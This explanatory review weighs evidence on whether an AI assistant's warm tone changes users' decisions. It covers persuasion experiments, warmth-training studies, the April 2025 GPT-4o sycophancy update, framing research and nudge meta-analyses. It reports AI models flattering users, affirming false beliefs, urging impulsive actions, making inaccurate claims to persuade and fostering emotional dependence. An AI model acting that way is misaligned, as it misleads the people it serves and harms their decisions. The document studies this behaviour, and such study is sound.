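Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) compared ways of persuading people in much larger experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers randomly gave each model one of eight instructions. The basic instruction was simply to be as persuasive as possible, and others described a particular strategy.

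Supplying plenty of facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points compared with a control group, while the basic instruction moved them by 8.3. Two strategies that depend more on the relationship with the listener, *deep canvassing* and *moral reframing*, did significantly worse than the basic instruction. In deep canvassing, which campaigners developed for doorstep conversations, the canvasser draws out the other person's views and listens to them before giving any arguments. Moral reframing connects the position to values the other person already holds.

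The researchers also counted the checkable factual claims in about 91,000 conversations. Strategies that led models to make more claims were generally more persuasive, and each extra claim corresponded to about 0.3 points of opinion change. Across the randomly assigned conditions, including different models and training methods, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable differences in persuasion.

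This is good evidence that facts persuade, but only indirect evidence about tone. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't compare the same facts in a warm and a cold voice. A model that uses its first few messages to ask questions has less room for arguments, so deep canvassing may have done badly because it delivered less substance. In the app builder's case, this would be like comparing a reply that discusses her savings with one that asks how she feels about her job. The experiment suggests that an assistant shouldn't give up reasons to make room for rapport, but it doesn't show what happens when the assistant offers both.

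The researchers randomly assigned strategies and models, not the number of claims. A different strategy or model can also change a reply's length, confidence and apparent effort. A model that lists 25 facts may impress people with its thoroughness even if they remember none of the facts.

"Substance" here can also be inaccurate. One version of GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62% of the time when it was told to use facts, and 78% of the time under other instructions. Inaccuracy didn't seem to help by itself, since telling a model to make up information didn't significantly increase persuasion. The models persuaded people by saying more, and they made more mistakes when they did.

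### An assistant at human speed

A later series of experiments tested the role of information by removing some of it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in text conversations about British policy. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for cash prizes. The AI still moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

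The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The researchers therefore tested another version of the AI that wrote about as briefly and slowly as the debaters. It made 12 claims per conversation, down from about 37, and its effect on opinions was 4.2 points smaller. The difference between its effect and that of debaters who had practised against the AI and studied its replies to their old conversations was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

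Participants also rated their conversation partners on scales from 0 to 100. The limits on length and speed lowered ratings by nearly 12 points each for strength of argument and how much people had learned, by 6.8 points for feeling understood, and by 6.4 points for enjoyment. Participants rated the constrained AI 7.5 points more human, but it was still less persuasive than the unconstrained AI. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage came mainly from information.

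That is probably right, but the AI's rapport ratings also fell somewhat when it lost the facts. Reply speed and length changed too, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each change contributed to the 4.2 points. The number of claims did predict persuasion better than the number of words, and accounted for 89% of the differences in average effect across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. Such a high figure is easier to reach with 13 averages than with thousands of individuals, whose opinions change for many other reasons.

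The debaters' own results suggest that persuasion doesn't depend only on facts. After coaching, they made 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a rise from about three claims to between four and five. The constrained AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. When the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the humans were 1.4 points more persuasive than the AI, with an interval from just below zero to 3.0. People may therefore have another way of persuading, which could be their manner but could just as well be a better choice of argument.

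The strategies that human persuaders reported don't show that their manner affected how persuasive they were. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuader relied more on stories, the other person's values or attentive listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones. However, the persuaders chose their own approach and may have turned to stories with people who seemed unlikely to respond to facts.

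The last experiment in the series measured donations. After a conversation with an AI or a professional fundraiser, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The researchers told the AI to explain, with concrete facts, what a donation achieves. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. People were choosing what to do with real money, though a small amount, and the result fits the substance view. But donors also found the AI more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the fundraisers, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the facts from the effect of the friendliness.

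People may not even weigh the claims. In these conversations, inaccurate claims were linked to persuasion about as closely as accurate ones, and people largely couldn't tell them apart. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that people may take a large number of arguments as a quick sign that the case is strong. If so, a long list of facts works much like a friendly greeting or an expert's title in the elaboration likelihood model. The reply's content would still persuade people, but they wouldn't be judging it on its merits.

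### What flattery does without the facts

Flattering assistants usually praise users and also supply arguments for their side, so it is hard to tell which of the two changes users' attitudes. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) separated them in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, the third experiment traced this mainly to the one-sided facts the chatbot presented, while its affirmation of the user mainly explained why people enjoyed the conversation.

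This is close to what the substance view predicts, because validation is more like warmth than a list of facts is. But validation isn't the same as warmth, since approval of a plan is part of a reply's substance. If even approval mainly affects enjoyment, a greeting or an emoji should affect her beliefs even less.

Participants thought the chatbots that disagreed with them were highly biased, but still became less extreme and less certain after talking to them. As with Cheng and colleagues' supposed human author, people's ratings of the adviser poorly predicted how much it influenced them. Both results are some evidence against the theory that a friendly manner works by making people trust the adviser.

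Conspiracy beliefs are a harder test, since people often hold them firmly. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that a conversation with an AI that presents evidence against a conspiracy theory can weaken a person's belief in it. The follow-up, *Just the facts*, investigated why by varying the conversation with GPT-4 in eight ways among 1,297 people. The effect held up under most of the changes, so it probably doesn't depend on one detail of how the AI conducts the conversation. Pennycook drew a similar lesson from the earlier work, telling MIT Sloan that evidence "matters much more than we thought it did", as long as it relates to what people believe.

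However, facts are well suited to correcting a conspiracy theory because there are facts that count against it. No fact settles whether the app builder should leave her job, and her reasons are ambiguous enough that a trusted source could affect how she interprets them.

### How much tone did these experiments change?

Someone who believes tone matters can reply that these experiments barely tested it. Cheng and colleagues compared a chatty reply with a plain one, and Yazan and colleagues' neutral assistant already seemed fairly warm. Neither experiment tested a contemptuous assistant or one that refused to engage. Even if tone strongly influences decisions, a small change in it would have a small effect, just as a slight improvement in the advice would.

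The conversations were also short. In the imagined disputes, people read a single reply. In the political experiments, the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes in the earlier series, and the typical one took 14 minutes in the later series. Many people consult the same assistant for months. If a friendly manner works as it does between people, by gradually building a relationship in which advice carries more weight, one conversation with an unfamiliar assistant is unlikely to show its effect.

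This reply is fair, but it isn't evidence that tone has a large effect. Somebody would still have to find that effect with a colder assistant or over a longer period. The low stakes of the experiments don't strengthen the reply much either. Most participants had nothing to lose, which is when the elaboration likelihood model predicts that friendly cues will matter most. If warmth doesn't noticeably change a decision about an imaginary flood barrier, there is no obvious reason to expect a larger effect on a decision that puts somebody's salary at stake.

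The evidence suggests that, within a single conversation, switching an assistant's tone from neutral to friendly changes people's judgements much less than reversing its advice does, and perhaps not at all. The two-by-two experiment supports this most directly. The political experiments show how much an assistant can achieve with facts, but provide less evidence about tone.

Tone could still affect decisions indirectly. Outside an experiment, the app builder can close the window after one curt reply and never see the reasons in the next. She may also be more willing to return to an assistant that approves of her, as participants in Cheng and colleagues' study were.

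## The case that tone changes what is said and who keeps listening

Most of the experiments described so far tried to keep the advice the same and vary only the tone. But when companies make an assistant friendlier, they retrain the model or rewrite its standing instructions, which may also change the claims and advice in its replies. The app builder might get a warm "go ahead" from an assistant whose colder version would have told her to keep her job. She may also talk to the friendlier assistant more often and so hear more of its advice. The case for an indirect effect is that these two changes influence decisions more than tone does directly.

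### What warmth training did to the answers

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether developers can change a model's tone without changing the facts it gives. They told GPT-4o to make ChatGPT's replies warmer in 1,617 real conversations while keeping the meaning and facts the same. They then trained five models, ranging from a small version of Meta's Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations.

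An early version of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) includes the instructions for the rewriting. They ruled out emojis and most greetings, and called for empathy, reassurance and validation of the user's feelings, as if to a trusted friend. This kind of warmth is closer to the substance of a reply than the cheerful openings in Yazan and colleagues' experiments. A model that learns to reassure people about their feelings may also learn to do so about their beliefs.

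The researchers then asked the models questions with known answers. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the test. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia, or about 7.4 points on average. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is more than the average rise in any of the four tests. According to a summary by Ibrahim and colleagues, a warm model asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina might begin with "Let's dive into this intriguing piece of history together".

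The gap in errors between warm and original models widened when the user stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Warm models then had an error rate 11 points higher than the originals, and were about 40% more likely to affirm the belief. The gap also widened when the user mentioned feeling sad, to 11.9 points, compared with 7.4 when the user only asked the question. This is worrying because unhappy people are among those most likely to want a warm assistant. Anger and happiness made no significant difference, and admiration for the model narrowed the gap to 5.2 points.

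Training can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average rise in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

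In the most important check, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a plain style they call cold. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 below, so training on these conversations doesn't by itself make a model less accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the cold and warm replies may have differed in more than warmth, but the warm models also did worse than the originals, which had no extra training.

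They also told three models to be warm, without any additional training. The losses were usually smaller and less consistent, although one model lost up to 14 points when users stated false beliefs. Writing such an instruction takes almost no effort, so many more people can do it than can retrain a model.

### From wrong answers to decisions

The study measured how warmth training changed the models' answers. Those changes would affect decisions only if they led people to act differently, and no one in the study read the answers and made decisions.

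For a rough estimate of the effect's size, suppose a neutral chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. In Yazan and colleagues' factual-question experiment, people accepted about 40% of a neutral chatbot's wrong answers, which here would be eight. If warmth training raises the number of wrong answers to about 27, people would accept about 11. If the friendly manner also raises acceptance to 52%, as that experiment tentatively suggests, they would accept about 14. The indirect effect (more wrong answers) and the direct effect (greater acceptance) would then each add about three accepted errors per 100 questions. The indirect effect has firmer support, at least on the model's side, because errors rose in all five models, while the rise in acceptance comes from a single experiment.

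The app builder's question has no known correct answer, so the relevant measure is how often the assistant approves of her plan. Ibrahim and colleagues report early evidence that warm models also affirm people too readily when giving personal advice. Suppose that, among 100 people in her position, the cold assistant says "go ahead" to 50 and the warm one to 61. In the earlier invented example, the resignation rate was 30 percentage points higher after the cold "go ahead" than after the cold "do not". Telling 11 more people to go ahead would therefore produce about three more resignations.

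That number is modest, given how strongly the advice affects people in the example, because 89 of the 100 get the same advice from either assistant. The indirect effect is the share of people whose advice changes, multiplied by the effect of that change on what they do, so it can be large only if warmth changes the advice often.

### Does warmth have to cost accuracy?

If developers can make a model warmer without changing its answers, tone need not affect decisions by this route. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that these declines come mostly from the training data. They trained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection that Ibrahim and colleagues used. They trained one version of each model on warm rewrites of the replies and another on the original replies.

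Training on the original replies lowered scores about as much as training on the warm ones. A Llama model's score on common misconceptions fell from 74% to 65% after either kind of training. A DeepSeek model's trivia score fell from 49% to 44% after warm training and to 35% after training on the original replies. Shi and colleagues suggest that long, casual chats prepare models poorly for short factual questions. When they trained the models on 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions, warm training did not change the Llama model's scores on misconceptions, trivia or medical knowledge.

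This is good evidence that a model can become warmer without forgetting facts, but weaker evidence about honesty and sycophancy. Warm training on well-matched examples lowered all three models' honesty scores on a test of whether they contradict their own beliefs under pressure, from 50% to 27% in the Llama model. Training that varied the tone by subject, such as firm for questions that invite flattery and warm for emotional support, gave a higher honesty score than uniform warmth each time. The sycophancy test could not show much harm from warmth, because the models already gave the sycophantic answer about 95% of the time before any of this training.

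The two studies may also disagree because their models differed in size. Shi and colleagues trained only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. Ibrahim and colleagues trained one model of that size, and it was the only one of theirs to lose general knowledge. Their cold training, which did little harm, used much larger models. Small models may get worse after almost any extra training. The obvious next test would be to train a large model on the unaltered replies, which neither team did.

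Instructions can also keep warmth from reducing accuracy. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every reply, its trivia score fell from 73% to 62%. When they told it to be warm about emotional matters and direct about factual ones, it got its highest trivia score.

Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, looked for the link inside Llama 2, an older and small model. They found the patterns of internal activity that go with warmth and with sycophancy, then pushed the model's activity towards or away from each. The two patterns overlap. Pushing away from sycophancy cut the share of test questions on which the model preferred the sycophantic answer from 85% to 46%, but it also cut the share on which it preferred the warm answer from 61.5% to 26.5%. A method that treats the patterns as independent kept warmth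 at 43% while holding sycophancy to 51.5%, so it separated them only partly. Pushing towards warmth alone did not increase sycophancy, perhaps because sycophancy was already so high.

It may be easier to remove sycophantic agreement directly. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), researchers disabled a small set of components that carry the user's stated opinion through the model. This substantially reduced the agreement and left factual accuracy largely intact, though the experiment did not examine warmth.

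Current commercial models still have trouble separating warmth from sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations where the user sometimes deserves validation and sometimes doesn't. With ordinary instructions, the models were often sycophantic but rarely cold. An instruction to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight, but it made seven of them significantly more likely to withhold validation that the user had earned. Even an instruction that explicitly allowed warmth had this effect in two of the four models tested with it. An app builder with a good plan could therefore get too little encouragement from an assistant told to put accuracy first.

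So warmth may well make the advice worse unless developers take care to prevent it. A company that adds a friendly personality and then tests the assistant only on mathematics and general knowledge could easily miss the change.

### Who keeps listening

The other indirect route is repeated use, because an assistant has more chances to influence somebody who returns every day. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, and that people rated approving replies as better and were more willing to return. But approval is part of a reply's content, and the question here is whether a friendly manner also brings people back.

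In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found a pattern of internal activity in a large Llama model associated with seeking a relationship with the user. They added or subtracted this pattern at five settings, from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (warm and sociable). They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one setting each, for a conversation of 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some people discussed emotional topics and others discussed British politics. A separate group of 1,506 people had one conversation each.

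Across the month, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a scale from 0 to 100. Appeal peaked at the moderate setting of +0.5 and fell at the friendlier setting of +1. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was at about +0.3, which would mean that ordinary assistants were already near the most appealing setting.

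The appeal of the relationship-seeking versions also faded, from an 11-point lead in the first conversation to a 4-point lead in the twentieth, partly because people grew to like the colder versions. But attachment grew. People's sadness when a conversation ended, which the researchers call separation distress, rose by about two points a week overall and faster with relationship-seeking versions. Much of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the assistant. About 23% of participants came to want the assistant more while liking it less, and Kirk and colleagues estimate that relationship-seeking behaviour adds one such person for every 23 who encounter it.

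People did not find the relationship-seeking versions more helpful (the difference was 0.2 points). Reliance, the measure closest to decisions, was 2.7 points higher with those versions (p = .042). But it combines acting on the assistant's advice with using its information and wanting to discuss problems with it, so the score could rise without people acting on the advice more. The versions also differed in more than tone, since a relationship-seeking model talks about its supposed feelings and experiences. And because everybody was supposed to talk to the model on the same schedule, the trial couldn't show whether people would choose to use a friendly assistant more.

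A trial by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI did measure time spent. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to ordinary text, a neutral and professional voice, or an engaging voice with more expressive intonation and content. People spent an average of 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging one.

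Comparing the two voices with each other is more useful than comparing them with text, because speaking and typing take different amounts of time. (People spent the least time with the text version, though it was at least as empathetic as the engaging voice.) People used the engaging voice for 36 seconds a day more than the neutral voice, or 11%. This difference is small, but the instruction to use ChatGPT for five minutes a day probably reduced it, since most people did little more than required. The difference might be larger among people who are free to stop after one curt reply.

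But more time with an assistant doesn't necessarily mean more advice from it. People with the engaging voice had more small talk, while people with the neutral voice had more conversations about advice and suggestions. The study measured minutes, not pieces of advice, and the neutral voice might have given more advice. If that pattern holds for ordinary use, a friendly assistant could take up more of the app builder's time and still have less influence over her job.

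Participants who used ChatGPT most were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end of the four-week trial. This is a correlation, and lonely people may have used it more in the first place. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show how four weeks of use affected people on average. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that the safety researchers wanted to nudge people in very long sessions to take a break, but that some at OpenAI thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough.

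People may feel closer to an assistant just from coming back to it, whatever its manner. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a five-day trial at Google DeepMind, 992 people discussed relationships with a model that either knew things about them or didn't. How close they felt to the model and how useful they found it depended more on repeated conversations than on what it knew about them. The trial didn't vary warmth, but it suggests that a friendly manner could have a lasting effect just by getting people to keep coming back for the first few days.

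### Three weeks of approval

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest test of an approving adviser. The study randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to an assistant that affirmed their views, one that stayed impartial, one that challenged them, or no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations over three weeks, about things like ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user's plan was questionable, so that easy approval could do harm.

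All three assistants had the same instructions on tone, but people with the approving one felt more understood and reported stronger intentions to act on its advice than people with either of the others. They also came closer to preferring the assistant over friends and family as a source of personal advice, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. Feeling understood statistically accounted for more than half of that shift. They were no more certain of their views than people with the impartial assistant, which suggests that the approval affected their relationship with the assistant more than their confidence.

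The assistants' tone may still have differed. To make the impartial assistant, the researchers had a second model remove validating language from its replies, which probably made them colder as well as less approving. Tone could therefore explain part of the effect.

In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three assistants without labels and chose one to continue with. The approving assistant was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say that its advice was the most useful. In the three-week trial, by contrast, dropout rates did not differ significantly between the three assistants. However, participants in the trial earned a bonus for finishing, while ordinary users aren't paid to keep using an assistant that argues with them.

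### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Both indirect routes seem to have operated in one case outside any experiment. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the update was meant to improve the default personality of a product with 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people and also changed what it told them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

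OpenAI's update gave new weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. People tend to reward agreement, so a model that learns from their ratings becomes more agreeable, which pleases the people who rate it next. Before the launch, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and went ahead because the users who had tried the model liked it.

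The commercial pressure continued after the rollback. According to the technology news site The Decoder, which summarised a New York Times investigation, OpenAI's head of product declared a "Code Orange" in October 2025. Users were not connecting emotionally enough with the newer GPT-5, and the company wanted 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

The episode shows that an update meant to improve a model's personality can also change its advice, even at a company well equipped to check for this. We can't tell from it how many people decided differently as a result. The update combined several changes, the model's tone and the substance of its advice changed together, and the full release lasted only a few days. Nobody followed the users who asked about their jobs that weekend and compared them with similar people who got the older model.

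OpenAI had part of what such a comparison needs. Before the launch, it ran an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version while others keep the old one. These tests track ratings, preferences and patterns of use, which would not show whether somebody had resigned. OpenAI's account gives no figures from this test.

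## What framing research predicts about a warm or cold reply

For more than forty years, psychologists have measured how the wording of a choice affects what people choose. If tone works the same way, their results suggest how large its effect could plausibly be.

### The disease problem

In the best-known example, *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine a disease that would probably kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group of 152 read how many lives each programme would save, and another group of 155 read how many people would die. The table shows what each group chose.

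| | Certain programme | Risky programme |
|---|---|---|
| **Lives saved** | 200 saved: chosen by 72% | One-third chance that all 600 are saved, two-thirds chance that nobody is: 28% |
| **Deaths** | 400 die: chosen by 22% | One-third chance that nobody dies, two-thirds chance that all 600 do: 78% |

The certain programme is the same in both rows, because if 200 of the 600 people live, 400 die. The risky programme is also the same in both, and each programme saves 200 people on average. Yet the share of people who chose the certain programme was 50 percentage points lower when the outcomes were described as deaths.

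Tversky and Kahneman explained this with *prospect theory*, their account of how people choose between risky options. In this theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, and the description can set that point. "Saved" suggests a reference point where all 600 people die, so each survivor is a gain, while "die" suggests one where everybody lives, so each death is a loss.

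A *value function* then turns the size of a gain or loss into how good or bad it seems. The function is curved, because the first 200 lives saved seem to matter more than the next 200. A square root has this shape and can stand in for the real function. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth √200, or about 14.1. Saving 600 is worth √600, or about 24.5, and a one-third chance of doing so is worth a third of that, about 8.2, so the certain programme looks better.

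For losses, the curve bends the other way. The certain death of 400 people has a value of −√400, or −20. A two-thirds chance of 600 deaths has a value of two thirds of −√600, or about −16.3, so the gamble looks less bad and most people take it.

The reversal comes from the curvature, perhaps helped by a tendency to give moderate and high probabilities too little weight. Prospect theory also holds that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. People often give this as the reason for the reversal, but it can't be, because it would multiply −20 and −16.3 by the same number and leave the gamble ahead.

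Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians, so expertise didn't prevent it. Fuller information may help. "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400, while the risky programme's description covers both possible outcomes. When the political scientist James Druckman described the certain programme as saving 200 people and letting 400 die, the framing effect disappeared. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* examined 81 variants of the problem, building on evidence that the effect can grow, vanish or reverse depending on which half of the outcome the descriptions mention.

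### Three kinds of framing

*All Frames Are Not Created Equal* (Levin, Schneider and Gaeth, 1998) distinguishes three kinds of framing. The disease problem is an example of *risky-choice framing*. In *attribute framing*, the wording describes one feature of a single thing positively or negatively. Levin and Gaeth had found, for example, that people thought ground beef tasted better if its label said "75% lean" instead of "25% fat". In *goal framing*, a message urges people to do something by stressing the benefits of doing it or the drawbacks of not doing it. For example, a leaflet might tell women that having a mammogram raises the chance of finding a tumour early, or that skipping one lowers it.

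Researchers usually report the size of these effects as *Cohen's d*, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) collects the main estimates. Kühberger's first analysis, in 1998, pooled more than 100 studies and gave d = 0.31 for framing effects in general. Twenty years later, he and Steiger repeated and extended it, corrected for unpublished results, and got d = 0.52.

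Large replications of the disease problem gave slightly higher figures. The Many Labs project, in which laboratories repeated well-known experiments and counted every result, found 0.60. A survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries found 0.61 on a similar scale. DeKay and colleagues replaced the people in the problem with animals, crops or money, and changed the numbers, the probabilities and the layout. The effect survived nearly all of these changes and averaged about 26 percentage points. The effect is therefore robust, but about half as large as in the original experiment.

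Attribute framing has a smaller effect, averaging d = 0.26 across 30 measurements published between 1997 and 2003. Kühberger also cites a pooled analysis of 25 studies about food, in which positive wording improved people's attitudes by 0.82 but their intentions by only 0.05. The effect shrinks or disappears when people can try the product. The app builder could do something similar by watching what happens in her two restaurants.

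Goal framing, the closest of the three to ordinary persuasion, has very little effect. Daniel O'Keefe and Jakob Jensen pooled many experiments comparing messages about gains with messages about losses, and Kühberger puts the differences they found at about d = 0.10. A later analysis of 24 randomised trials on cancer found that stressing losses somewhat increased screening in the short run, but framing didn't change attitudes or intentions.

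The average of 0.44 for goal framing in the studies from 1997 to 2003 may not contradict this, because it counts every difference between the two messages as positive, whichever message did better. Chance differences therefore add up instead of cancelling out. Even if two messages were equally persuasive, two groups of 50 people would typically differ by about 0.16.

### Is tone a frame?

Neither a greeting nor "Great idea!" gives the app builder a new description of what will happen if she resigns or stays, although "Great idea!" does judge her plan. Neither phrase turns a gain into a loss or moves her reference point, so prospect theory gives no reason to expect her choice to reverse. The disease problem, which people often cite to show the power of words, is therefore poor evidence that a friendly assistant changes decisions.

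Other wording does change the description. Suppose one assistant tells her that "most founders learn a lot even when they fail", and another that "most founders fail". The first claim is about what founders learn and the second is about how many fail, so the replies differ in substance, although many people would call this a difference in tone. Druckman calls this *emphasis framing*, in which each version draws attention to different considerations. He contrasts it with *equivalency framing*, in which the versions are logically interchangeable, as in the disease problem.

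An equivalency frame is harder to classify. Suppose that three in ten apps like hers are still running after two years. An assistant could tell her that, or that seven in ten have closed. The two statements are true in exactly the same circumstances, so they have the same substance and differ only in manner.

Hopeful framing is different from warmth. A reply can present the same statistic in a hopeful but curt way ("Three in ten survive") or a gloomy but kind way ("I'm so sorry to tell you this, but seven in ten close"). An experimenter could vary hopefulness and friendliness separately, but none of the chatbot experiments described so far did.

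A listener may take slightly different meanings even from these statements. Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson showed in 2003 that people are more likely to call a glass "half empty" if it used to be full, so a listener can learn something from the speaker's choice of words. If an adviser mentions the apps that survive, the app builder might reasonably infer that three in ten is a good rate. But an assistant told to be upbeat would mention the survivors whatever the rate was, so she would be wrong to infer this from its reply.

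The four replies in the table use the same framing within each row and different framing between rows. "Gives you time to build" and "runs out quickly" describe the same eight months of savings, and "already willing to try the app" and "neither restaurant has offered to pay" describe the same two restaurants. These are emphasis frames, and the two in each pair come with opposite advice. We can therefore learn more from framing research about the effect of the advice and reasons than about the effect of the greeting.

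Tone could still affect decisions indirectly through framing, if models that developers make friendlier also tend to choose hopeful descriptions. The extroverted financial adviser in Takayanagi and colleagues' experiment dwelt on a stock's attractions and skipped over its drawbacks, which is emphasis framing. An app builder who suspects this can ask the assistant to describe the same prospects with the opposite framing. Druckman's result suggests that seeing both descriptions would help.

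### How much the form of a message matters

The framing results don't carry over directly, so research on message design in general is a better guide. Researchers have run at least 1,149 studies, with 280,591 participants, on 30 choices in writing a persuasive message. These include whether to tell a story or give statistics, whether to be funny, and how intense the language should be.

The typical choice makes little difference. The median of the 30 average effects is a correlation of 0.10, or a d of about 0.20, and the largest average is a correlation of 0.29. Even under the most favourable conditions that researchers have identified, such as a particular audience or topic, the typical correlation is only 0.13.

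These are differences between two versions of a message, so they don't show that messages fail to persuade. If a story and a set of statistics both change many people's minds, the difference between their effects can still be close to zero.

The effects also vary widely from one message to the next. For the typical choice, the 95% *prediction interval*, the range in which the effect in the next similar study should fall 95% of the time, runs from a correlation of −0.16 to 0.37. For 28 of the 30 choices, the interval includes both negative and positive values, so the version that is better on average will sometimes be worse.

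This makes Yazan and colleagues' two conflicting results less puzzling. The typical prediction interval for d runs from about −0.3 to 0.8. The factual-question result (d ≈ 0.4) falls inside that interval, and the flood-barrier result (d = −0.30) falls just inside it. Warmth might well help in one setting and hurt in another, as most features of a message seem to do.

Warmth isn't one of the 30 choices. Some of them, such as the strength of the arguments and the amount of evidence, change the substance of a message, and a greeting probably has less effect than those. *You're Definitely Wrong, Maybe* (Martel, Mosleh and Rand, 2021) offers a closer comparison. It examined whether the style of a correction affects how people respond when somebody corrects false information on social media. Earlier studies disagreed about whether a correction should be polite and hedged or direct, and this one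 found that style had minimal effect. Hedging also weakens a claim, so the study didn't isolate tone either, but the weaker claim should have made a difference between the styles easier to find.

### The dispute over nudges

A *nudge* is a change in how a choice is presented that predictably alters what people do, without removing any options or significantly changing the financial incentives. Examples include reminders, simpler letters and a new default (the option people get if they do nothing). Research on nudges is useful here because much of it measures what people do.

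In 2022, Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 effects of nudging from 212 publications and found an average of d = 0.43. Researchers and journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, which makes the published average too high, especially if the studies are small. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) adjusted the same data for this bias and got an average of 0.04, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.14.

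The nudges most like a reworded reply are those that only change the information people get, and the correction reduced their average effect from 0.25 to 0.00. For nudges that change the structure of the choice, for example by setting a default, the average fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a wide interval that includes 0.43.

Some nudges may work even if the average effect is zero, and Maier and colleagues found evidence that effects differ between studies. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, also found an average near zero after correcting for publication bias. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that both reanalyses imply a wide spread of true effects, and that the positive effects average 0.26 in one model and 0.44 in the other.

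Those two figures are less reassuring than they look. If true effects were spread evenly around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, half of all nudges would backfire, yet the positive half would still average about 0.4. A designer can rely on that average only if she knows in advance which nudges will work.

Replication Index's other, stronger objection is that the corrections assume true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. If that curve is centred near zero, many effects must be negative. About 91% of the published effects are positive, so the corrections imply that many negative ones went unpublished. But perhaps nudges rarely backfire, and most have a tiny positive effect while a few have a large one. The published results would look much the same in either case.

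DellaVigna and Linos (2020), in *RCTs to Scale*, avoided this problem by getting the results of every trial, published or not, from two teams that run nudges for American governments. They analysed 126 trials with more than 23 million people. The typical trial tested a letter or email that encouraged people to do something like pay a bill or join a savings plan. On average, the nudges raised the share of people who did so by 1.4 percentage points, from 17.2%. In 26 comparable trials from academic journals, the average rise was 8.7 points.

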